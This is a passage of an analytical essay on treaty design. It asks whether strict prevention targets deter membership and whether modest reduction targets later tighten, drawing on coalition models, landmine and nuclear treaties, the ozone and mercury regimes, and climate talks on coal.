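In November 2014, UNHCR started a campaign to end statelessness within ten years. The campaign revived the aim that governments had set aside in 1959, but as a political goal with no legal duty. UNHCR asked states to join both conventions, register births, let mothers pass on their nationality and settle existing cases, a task the Commission had thought too difficult.

The campaign missed its target by a wide margin. UNHCR still counted about 4.4 million stateless people at the end of 2023 and believed the true number was higher. That count is not comparable with UNHCR's 2014 estimate of ten million or more, because it covers only people whom governments and the agency had recorded. More than half a million stateless people gained a nationality during the decade. In 2019 Kyrgyzstan became the first country to announce that it had resolved every known case on its territory,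 although it had not joined the 1961 convention. In October 2024, UNHCR replaced the campaign with an alliance of governments and organisations that has the same aim but no ten-year deadline.

The convention took half a century to gain its first 38 parties and about 11 years to gain the next 40. Its articles had not changed, so their strictness cannot by itself explain why so many states had stayed out. The rise began around the convention's 50th anniversary in 2011, before the campaign started, when UNHCR was already pressing governments to join. Persistent lobbying by UNHCR, which had staff in the countries concerned, is a plausible cause. The agency had done much less of this for most of the convention's first 50 years.

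## Whether prevention targets keep out the states that matter

Bert Röling warned in 1954 that fewer states would join a more rigid convention, and economists later developed this idea into a formal theory. No authority can make a state join a treaty or keep to it, so the economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each member must do at least as well inside it as outside. Barrett had predicted in 1994 that environmental treaties would require either a little of many states or a lot of a few, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!* (2008), added that countries with modest targets may achieve more in total because more of them take part. Prevention sets a target of zero, the most ambitious possible, so this theory, if right,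 is a serious objection to it.

### A model of who joins

Suppose ten identical states can each make an effort against a shared danger, for example by cutting pollution. Each unit of effort by any state gives every state a benefit of 1. An effort of q units costs the state making it q²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. A state that considers only itself stops at one unit, where the cost of a little more effort equals its own benefit from it. World effort without a treaty is therefore 10. If each state also counted the benefit to the other nine, it would make ten units of effort, and world effort would be 100.

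Now suppose k states form a treaty and count the benefit to all members. Each should then do k units. But a member that leaves can go back to one unit and still benefit from the others' work, although the remaining members will do less because their group is smaller. To make the treaty more modest, the members can agree to do only a fraction a of the full amount, or ak units each. A member will stay if

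a(2k − 1) − a²k²/2 ≥ 1/2

The first term is the treaty effort that would disappear if the member left, including its own. The second is the cost of its own effort. The 1/2 on the right is the net benefit of the one unit of effort it would make as an outsider.

With full effort (a = 1) and three members, the left side is 5 − 4.5, which just meets the condition. With four members it is 7 − 8, so somebody leaves. The largest stable treaty has three members doing three units each, and the seven outsiders add one each. The same calculation for weaker treaties gives these results:

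| Effort required of members | Largest stable membership | Units per member | World effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | – | 10 |
| Full | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Half | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Three tenths | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Full, if all ten stayed (not stable) | – | 10 | 100 |

Each member makes three units of effort under each of the three treaties, so the weaker rule works because more states contribute. All ten states would accept a requirement of up to about 35 per cent of full effort, for a world total of 35 units, but above that level at least one would gain by leaving. The best treaty in this example therefore achieves about a third of the ideal.

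In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) analyses a more general version of the model and finds that the modest treaty usually also leaves the world better off. The cost of effort rises steeply, so it is cheaper to share the work among more countries. But he could not rule out cases where countries that start with no treaty settle for a modest one that achieves less than an ambitious one would have.

### Where the model may mislead

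Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for many problems the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments disappears once members may set their policies at different levels. Reluctant states can then join on easier terms without weakening the duties of the rest. This helps a reduction treaty more than a ban, because a reduction treaty can give each state a different quota, while a ban cannot easily allow some states more than zero. A ban can still give states different deadlines.

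Some states will also join a treaty whatever its terms. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives the example of EU members, which cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the Union joins. Weakening a treaty gains little if most of the willing states would accept a strict one and few others can be persuaded to join. Harstad notes that the Kyoto Protocol imposed cuts on only 37 countries, while the softer Paris Agreement has 195 signatories. This fits the theory, but he warns that two climate treaties are too few to learn much from.

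Studies of larger numbers of treaties give the theory less support. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed dilemma "too simple and probably misleading", because a treaty can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. A conference paper of the same title reports that countries do not appear to avoid environmental treaties that require deeper co-operation, and that positive incentives and procedures for settling disputes attract members. This evidence is also limited, because governments write treaties with likely members in mind, so the terms that would have driven everyone away rarely reach the final text.

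The model also assumes that a little more effort always brings a little more benefit, whereas a catastrophe may begin at a threshold. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discusses an experiment in which six players each had €40. Unless the group paid in €120, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Only half of the ten groups succeeded, but the players could not talk to one another. Barrett calculated that if all six joined a treaty, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one left, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them, and the leaver could either pay the missing €36 or probably lose everything. Nobody would leave, because either choice would give the leaver €4 on average instead of €20.

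A demanding treaty can therefore keep all its members if everyone knows where disaster begins. When Barrett made the threshold uncertain, co-operation normally collapsed, because a state that did less would then make disaster only somewhat more likely. Governments seldom know exactly where the danger starts, so fear of catastrophe may help a strict treaty less than its supporters hope.

Finally, in the model, each unit of effort is equally useful, no matter which state makes it. This is roughly true for greenhouse gases but false for a weapon that only a few states own.

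### Two treaties on landmines

Governments wrote two treaties on antipersonnel mines within a year and a half, one restricting the mines and one banning them. States could join either, both or neither, so their choices test the theory better than the statelessness drafts do, because only one of those drafts opened for signature.

The restrictions are in Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in May 1996. The protocol lets armies keep and use antipersonnel mines that contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines laid outside fenced and guarded areas must destroy themselves within 30 days. One in ten may fail to do so, but a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that laid a million of these mines could legally leave a thousand live ones in the ground. States could also delay meeting the metal and self-destruction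 requirements for up to nine years.

The convention's consensus rule had given every state with a large stock of mines a veto, and many governments and campaigners thought the result far too weak. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments that wanted the ban met in Oslo in September 1997 to agree on the text. They adopted rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, so no single state had a veto.

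In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North. It also wanted to keep the antipersonnel mines that it packs together with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them. Its other requests were a nine-year delay before some duties applied and an easier way to leave the treaty in wartime. American officials argued that the lives of troops in Korea were at stake, and that the text already let other countries fit their anti-tank mines with devices that explode when someone handles them. The second argument was reasonable, because those devices serve much the same purpose as the antipersonnel mines the United States wanted to keep.

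Most of the other delegations refused. They feared that an exception for one country would lead others to ask for their own. Denmark had made a similar complaint about the exceptions in the statelessness drafts. On 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the ban the next day. The ban allows no reservations and requires members to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can get extensions for clearance.

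The exceptions might have brought the United States in, but they might also have weakened the treaty without getting it to join. Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

### Who joined the ban, and what it achieved

In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban, and it entered into force in March 1999. By late 2026 it had 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The amended protocol has a little over 100. The stricter treaty therefore has about 50% more members than the looser one, which is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts.

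But the looser treaty has the members with the largest armies. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all belong to the protocol, and none has joined the ban. Many members of the ban owned few mines and gave up little by joining. Others had minefields to clear and could expect help. Choosing a total ban did not reduce the number of members, but it seems to have kept out several of the states that valued mines most.

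Members of the ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The protocol had no comparable result, because it does not require members to give up mines that meet its standards. Non-members, above all Russia, still stockpile tens of millions.

Casualties are harder to interpret. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor* recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The number then rose above 8,000 in 2016, during the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. In 2025 it was 6,929, the most since 2020. That is slightly above the average since the ban began, as Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) gives a total of 165,724 from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year.

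These figures include other explosives left behind by wars, and they depend on how well each country keeps records. They are also a weak measure of how the treaty works among its members, because half of the world's casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have joined neither treaty. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria had 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Myanmar both the army and its opponents lay mines, while in Syria people were returning to land mined during the civil war. Afghanistan had the most casualties of any member, with almost 500.

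The protocol's record suggests that membership alone does not restrain a powerful state. Russia joined this looser treaty in 2005, but it evidently did little to change how Russia fought. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Russian forces have used antipersonnel mines on a vast scale since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, causing thousands of casualties. They have also adapted commercial drones to scatter mines in and around the city of Kherson, killing dozens of civilians.

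### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. These five states were the first members to leave, and all cited the threat to security in their region. Withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is at war when that period ends, so all five had left by the end of February 2026.

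They appear to mean it. Poland wants to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland destroyed about a million after it joined in 2012. The mines the two countries want equal more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed since the ban began.

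Ukraine is still a member but announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty does not allow such a suspension. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used antipersonnel mines, some of them dropped by drones.

The model leaves out the possibility that an outsider makes membership more dangerous, as Russia did for its neighbours with its mines and its invasion of Ukraine. In the model, an outsider is a problem only because it does too little. A state that feels safe may join a weapons ban without its rival, then regret it when the rival becomes a threat. But a threat does not always outweigh the reasons for membership, since Lebanon joined the ban in the middle of a conflict.

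The five states that left still belong to the amended protocol, so its rules on detection and self-destruction still bind them. Having this fallback may have made leaving easier, because a government could say that it was still following international rules on mines.

### Article VI and the nuclear ban

The contrast is sharper for nuclear weapons, where possessors accepted a soft promise but refused a strict ban. The promise is Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The aim is zero weapons, but the article has no deadline, no figures for cuts and no inspectors. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that governments must also conclude such negotiations, but it did not say when.

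The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the treaty on these terms. The promise was part of a bargain in which the other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members have complained for decades that the five have not kept their side.

The number of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. Most of that fall came with the end of the Cold War and through agreements between Washington and Moscow, so Article VI accounts for only part of it. The UN Secretary-General warned in April 2026 that the number was rising for the first time in decades, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February. In May, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third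 time in a row. Negotiators failed to agree even after removing from the draft a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a new treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Other governments, frustrated with this record, wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and adopted it in July 2017. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another country deploy these weapons on their territory, or help anyone do what the treaty forbids, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The last two rules are a problem for the European allies that host American bombs, so the treaty keeps out those allies as well as the countries that possess nuclear weapons.

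By the end of 2026 the treaty had 75 members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine boycotted its first review conference (covered in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). The treaty allows a nuclear-armed state to join before disarming, if the state takes its weapons off alert at once and destroys them within ten years under an agreed plan. But on the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they never intended to join it. They objected to giving up nuclear deterrence, so a longer timetable would not have changed their position.

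The ban's 75 members had no nuclear weapons when they joined, so it has not yet removed any warheads. Nearly all of them had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to get any. Critics have worried that the ban could draw support away from the older treaty. The ban's members deny this and describe the two as complementary, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

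### Whether a ban can influence states outside it

Supporters of both bans reply that a ban can change the behaviour of governments that never join. If most of the world regards a weapon as shameful, an outsider that uses it damages its relations with other governments, and its allies may refuse to help.

Landmines provide the best evidence for this. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch now counts 15 states outside the treaty that make them or keep the option to do so, and only five that appear to be producing or developing them. One of the five, Poland, was a member until this year. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped. The United States never joined, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and several presidents restricted them further.

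It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the ban. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign against mines or the army's own doubts about them must explain that decision. The restraint has also proved fragile. The Biden administration sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on their use in 2025. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) cites researchers who concluded from photographs and video that American forces may have dropped mines from the Gator system in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The researchers identified anti-vehicle mines, which the ban does not cover. But Gator was designed to scatter anti-vehicle and antipersonnel mines together, and the Americans tried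 to exempt such mixed systems at Oslo.

The norm against landmines seems to have influenced states outside the treaty most when they had little need for mines. It did not stop Russia or Myanmar from using them in wars their governments considered vital, nor did it stop Ukraine, which had promised never to use them.

The evidence for the nuclear ban is weaker. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the review conference had already affected two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had widened its compensation for test victims during the conference. She said both governments knew that the conference would take up this issue. The timing suggests a link, but both measures also had domestic causes. They deal with the victims of past tests, and neither country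 reduced its arsenal. Another 46 states attended as observers, which shows interest in the treaty, though sending a delegation takes little effort.

The nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and some are adding more. If the nuclear ban treaty is restraining them, the effect is too small to see in the number of warheads. The treaty only entered into force in 2021, however, and norms can take a long time to work.

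### Many states or a few possessors

In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts shared problems by how many states have to act, as the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) explains in a review. One capable state could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change requires effort from most large emitters, but Monaco can stay out without doing much harm. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the disease can spread again from the last place that still has it.

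Landmines are closest to the climate case. A country that stops laying mines and clears its fields protects the people who live there, whatever the United States or Russia does. A ban that leaves out the largest armies can therefore prevent many deaths, and each new member adds to the protection.

The world's nuclear arsenals are different, because nine states own all of them and two of those own about 90 per cent. If the United States and Russia each cut their stocks by a fifth, some 2,200 warheads would go, whereas none would go if 50 more states without nuclear weapons joined the ban. Drafters who want to shrink a hazard with so few owners have to start from what those owners will accept, which may be only a limit. But if the aim is to stop the hazard from spreading, every state that could build it counts, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's near-universal membership is worth a great deal.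 Most states without nuclear weapons joined that treaty even though it totally bans them from acquiring any.

States that have a weapon sometimes join a ban on it. The United States and Russia had the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons and still joined the convention that bans them. Whether such a state joins depends on how much its government thinks it needs the weapon, and governments can change their minds about that, as the five European states did about mines.

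Drafters can also try to make it harder to stay out. They can make a treaty take effect only once particular states have joined, which assures each of them that it will not be bound alone. The 1996 nuclear test ban requires 44 named states to ratify, and it has still not entered into force, because any one of the 44 can hold it up. Trade restrictions have worked better. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. The MIRI agreement would use access to AI chips in the same way. This pressure works only if members control something outsiders need, which again depends on a few of the most important states joining at the start.

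## Whether reduction targets tighten over time

Supporters of reduction targets hope that a limit such as Draft B's ten tonnes of Q will fall, because companies short of Q will look for substitutes and governments will find it easier to lower an existing limit than to agree on a first one. Opponents expect the limit to stay where it is, because factory owners will lobby to keep their plants open and ministers can tell voters that they have already dealt with the problem. Both outcomes have occurred under past treaties, sometimes under the same one.

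### Ozone: from a halving to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in the sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community (EC) cut CFC use in spray cans by about a third. It also froze the capacity of its CFC factories, which cost little because they were running well below that limit.

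Each side then wanted the world to adopt its own rule. According to the essay *ozone diplomacy* (2019), the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays in 1983, arguing from experience that the alternatives were practical and affordable. The EC, adopting its industry's position, wanted a cap on factory capacity. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits.

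Talks on a protocol began in December 1986. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. In *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), a discussion paper for the first session, the European Community accepted that world opinion was moving towards stricter controls. It noted that governments did not agree on an acceptable level of emissions, and suggested a "staged approach" starting with an urgent first step. Stages suited both sides because the Americans could treat the first one as progress towards near-elimination, while the Europeans did not have to commit themselves to the later ones.

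The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise between these positions. A country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could use no more than that from 1989, 80,000 tonnes from 1993 and 50,000 from 1998. Developing countries that used little got ten more years. A two-thirds majority of members could cancel the final cut if they accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

Within three years, the members of the Montreal Protocol had replaced its planned halving of CFC use with a ban. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996 for industrialised countries. An industrialised country that had expected to use 50,000 tonnes in 1998 had to stop two years earlier. Developing countries had until 2010.

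New evidence was one reason the Montreal targets tightened. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but the negotiators in Montreal did not yet know what caused it. Aircraft measurements later in 1987 linked it to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so halving their production would only slow the build-up. Scientists estimated that emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop concentrations from rising.

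### Substitutes and the adjustment procedure

Substitutes made it possible to act on this evidence. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there were a market for them. The company still resisted deep cuts. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a letter to the US Senate from early March 1988 in which DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, denied that the science called for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later, after the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

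In one respect, a ban suited DuPont better than a limit, because customers would pay for a more expensive replacement only if they could no longer buy the original. Other users needed no new chemical. Some electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

The protocol also made tightening unusually easy. Members have to amend the protocol to control a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. But they can "adjust" the size and date of cuts for a chemical already on the list. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing members and a majority of industrialised members. An adjustment binds every member six months after official notice, without ratification. A government that had promised to halve its CFC use could therefore be required to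 end it, unless it left the treaty. Members must also review the controls at least every four years.

In practice, the parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped them reach it, because a government that can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

Staying outside the Montreal Protocol became expensive because members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. China and India, which could make their own CFCs, did not sign in 1987. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after industrialised countries had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

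### Exemptions and the phase-down of HFCs

The protocol's exemptions give some support to the opposite claim, that limits become lasting permission. Exporters can still fumigate timber and other goods with unlimited amounts of methyl bromide, a pesticide, under an exemption that does not expire. But countries that wanted to keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers had to apply repeatedly and show that patients had no good alternative, and the last of these exemptions ended in the mid-2010s. Similar exemptions for farmers' use of methyl bromide in industrialised countries fell from roughly 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to almost nothing.

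Another open-ended exemption lets companies use controlled chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent of production would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are setting back the ozone layer's recovery. The exemption has probably lasted partly because nobody had to defend it every year.

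Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, this time agreeing to phase the chemicals down rather than out. Industrialised countries must cut their HFC use by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent by the mid-2040s, but the amendment sets no date for ending the remaining use.

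Governments had reasons to stop short of zero. Some replacements are flammable, and air conditioning is harder to redesign for very hot countries. HFCs are also one of many causes of warming, so a small remaining amount does limited damage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that by October 2026 almost all parties had met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023 and fallen in 2024. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, counts 164 parties and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In *10 Years After Kigali* (2026), Kaur, Doniger and colleagues explain that the environmental group NRDC wants faster cuts. The adjustment procedure would allow them, but ten years is too short to tell whether the limit will stay at 15 per cent.

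### What happened to the ozone layer

The protocol has ended 99.5 per cent of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press. Their concentration over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. UN agencies publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

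The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes this to the weather and says the recovery is still on track. According to a NASA scientist in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the hole covered up to 10.5 million square miles and would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That report expects recovery by the 2070s, slightly later than the 2022 assessment projected.

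The ozone layer's recovery depended on bans adopted after the 1987 Montreal Protocol, because the protocol's original cuts would only have slowed the rise of chlorine in the stratosphere. The modest first treaty was valuable mainly because governments used it to reach those bans.

### Mercury and the change of target for dental fillings

The rules on mercury are a second case of tightening. The Minamata Convention of 2013 banned many products outright, including most mercury batteries and thermometers, but only required parties to "phase down" the use of dental amalgam, a filling material that contains mercury. Each party had to choose at least two of nine measures, such as promoting alternatives or teaching dentists to use them, so a government could comply by doing very little.

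In 2022 the parties added rules against using amalgam in children under 15 and in pregnant or breastfeeding women. At a conference in Geneva from 3 to 7 November 2025, they agreed to end its use by 2034. According to the United Nations, they did this by amending Annex A, the convention's list of products. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists the phase-out among the conference's most notable achievements.

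Dentists' organisations had lobbied for a later date and an exception, and got both. In *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025), the FDI World Dental Federation takes credit for delaying the ban on making, importing or exporting amalgam from 2030 to 2034. The exception applies whenever a dentist considers amalgam necessary, according to the Council of the European Union's *Sixth meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP6)* (2025). The target is close to zero if dentists rarely use this exception, but amounts to a stricter phase-down if they use it routinely. The target has therefore changed on paper, but its effect in practice is untested.

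The treaty also followed national practice more than it led it. Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* (2025) reports that about 50 of the convention's 153 parties, including every EU country, had already phased out amalgam. Dentists there had shown that resin and other fillings could replace it. The original phase-down may have encouraged these countries to stop using amalgam, but concern about pollution and patients' preference for white fillings did too.

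The Minamata Convention has not tightened its target for small-scale gold mining as it has for dental fillings, although mining releases far more mercury. Miners mix mercury with crushed ore because it binds to the gold, then burn the mercury off. Governments must still "reduce, and where feasible eliminate" this use, as they agreed in 2013. Mercury-free methods exist, but they usually require equipment and training that poor miners cannot afford. A ban would also be much harder to enforce on millions of miners, many of them working illegally, than on the specialist manufacturers of filling materials.

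### Separate lists for persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that last for years, build up in animals and people, and travel long distances. It puts its prevention and reduction targets in separate annexes. Annex A lists chemicals that parties must eliminate, and Annex B lists those they must restrict. Annex C covers chemicals, such as dioxins, that people produce unintentionally when they burn waste or smelt metal.

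During the Stockholm Convention negotiations, from 1998 to 2000, the environmental group WWF called for a worldwide ban on the insecticide DDT by 2007. Hundreds of doctors and malaria researchers objected, because health workers in poor countries sprayed it inside houses to kill mosquitoes. Negotiators put DDT in Annex B, which allows its use against disease-carrying insects and requires parties to review at least every three years whether they still need it. DDT is still in that annex more than 20 years later, although far fewer countries now use it.

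Governments negotiating the Stockholm Convention argued about dioxins until the last session, in Johannesburg. The European Union wanted the treaty to aim for elimination. The United States and several other industrialised countries thought that unrealistic, because even a well-run incinerator can produce traces of dioxin. They compromised in Article 5, which sets the goal of "continuing minimization and, where feasible, ultimate elimination". The compromise kept elimination in the text, much as the International Law Commission had done in its draft on reducing statelessness. The article does not settle who decides what is feasible, and the parties have never replaced the phrase with a date.

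The lists have nevertheless grown stricter. The convention started with 12 chemicals and now covers more than 30. Parties placed nearly all the additions in Annex A, and in 2019 they withdrew most of the permitted uses of PFOS, a stain repellent they had added to Annex B ten years earlier. The rules on exemptions also help, because a specific exemption under Annex A normally expires after five years, and once no country is registered for it, no country can register again. The "acceptable purposes" in Annex B, including malaria control, have no expiry date.

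### Coal after Glasgow

Governments weakened the proposed target for coal. On 13 November 2021, at the end of the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the draft decision called for a "phase-out" of unabated coal power, meaning power stations that do not capture their carbon dioxide. China objected to the language. India's environment minister asked how developing countries could promise to phase out coal while they still had to deal with poverty, and proposed "phase-down" instead. The United States and China had used the same term in a joint declaration three days earlier. Switzerland and several island states protested but accepted the change to save the rest of the agreement.

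The wording on coal has not become stricter since. In Dubai in 2023, governments repeated the pledge to phase down coal and agreed for the first time to "transition away" from all fossil fuels, though more than 100 countries had wanted a phase-out. In Belém in 2025, over 80 countries asked for a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise, but the final text referred only to the "UAE Consensus", as ImpactAlpha's *Global climate summit salvages an agreement* reports. OGN News judged that text weaker on fossil fuels than Glasgow's.

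The next conference, in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall decision. The last draft did not mention fossil fuels but kept references to carbon capture, which opponents feared would justify continued fossil fuel production, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries for blocking stronger language and says a majority refused to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which threatened to walk out, and say many developing countries would have accepted the draft. On either account, the countries that wanted a stricter text could not get one by consensus, and the climate convention's parties have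 never agreed on a general voting rule that would let a majority decide.

These decisions are weaker evidence about treaties than the ozone protocol is, because the coal wording sets no figures and creates no clear duty for any one country. India and China might have behaved much the same if the Glasgow text had kept "phase-out". World coal use rose from about eight billion tonnes in 2021 to about 8.8 billion in 2024.

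Some governments have responded by working outside the formal talks. Colombia and the Netherlands arranged a separate conference for 2026, and growing coalitions in Antalya backed roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Governments did something similar with landmines in the 1990s, when those dissatisfied with a weak protocol wrote a ban outside the talks that had produced it.

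### Long-range nuclear weapons

American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons did tighten, over almost 40 years, but then they lapsed.

| Treaty | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| **SALT I** (1972) | About 1,700 missile launchers for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union | Expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it |
| **SALT II** (1979) | 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers each | Never ratified, but both sides broadly kept to it until 1986 |
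| **START I** (1991) | 6,000 warheads each | Both sides met the limit by 2001; expired in 2009 |
| **START II** (1993) | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each | Never entered into force |
| **Moscow Treaty** (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| **New START** (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The first limit, SALT I, let the hazard grow because it froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile. A launcher could therefore go from one warhead to three or more without violating the treaty. The number of American long-range warheads at least doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

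From START I to New START, the warhead limit fell by about three-quarters, although the treaties counted warheads differently. Most of this reduction came after the Cold War had ended, when both governments wanted fewer weapons anyway. New START did not limit short-range weapons or warheads in storage. In 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300, far more than the 1,550 that the treaty allowed each to deploy.

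Limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons stopped tightening after 2010. Barack Obama proposed a further cut of up to a third in 2013, but Russia showed little interest and complained about American missile defences. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a successor. The only American-Russian treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, signed in 1987, had already ended in 2019.

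### What separates the two groups

The ozone protocol had four advantages that the other cases shared only in part:

| Hazard | Substitute | How states can tighten the rule | Cost of staying outside | Who makes or uses the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Available for most uses within a few years | Adjustment that binds every member | Loss of trade | A small number of chemical companies |
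| **Dental amalgam** | Available and widely used | Annex amendment that a state can refuse | Small | Specialist manufacturers and many dentists |
| **Mercury in gold mining** | Available, but hard for poor miners to afford | Amendment that states must ratify | Small | Millions of miners |
| **Coal** | Increasingly cheap, but slow to install | Consensus among nearly 200 parties | None under the treaties | Thousands of mines and power stations |
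| **Long-range nuclear weapons** | None that the owners accept | New treaty each time | None, and outsiders may gain | Two governments under these treaties |

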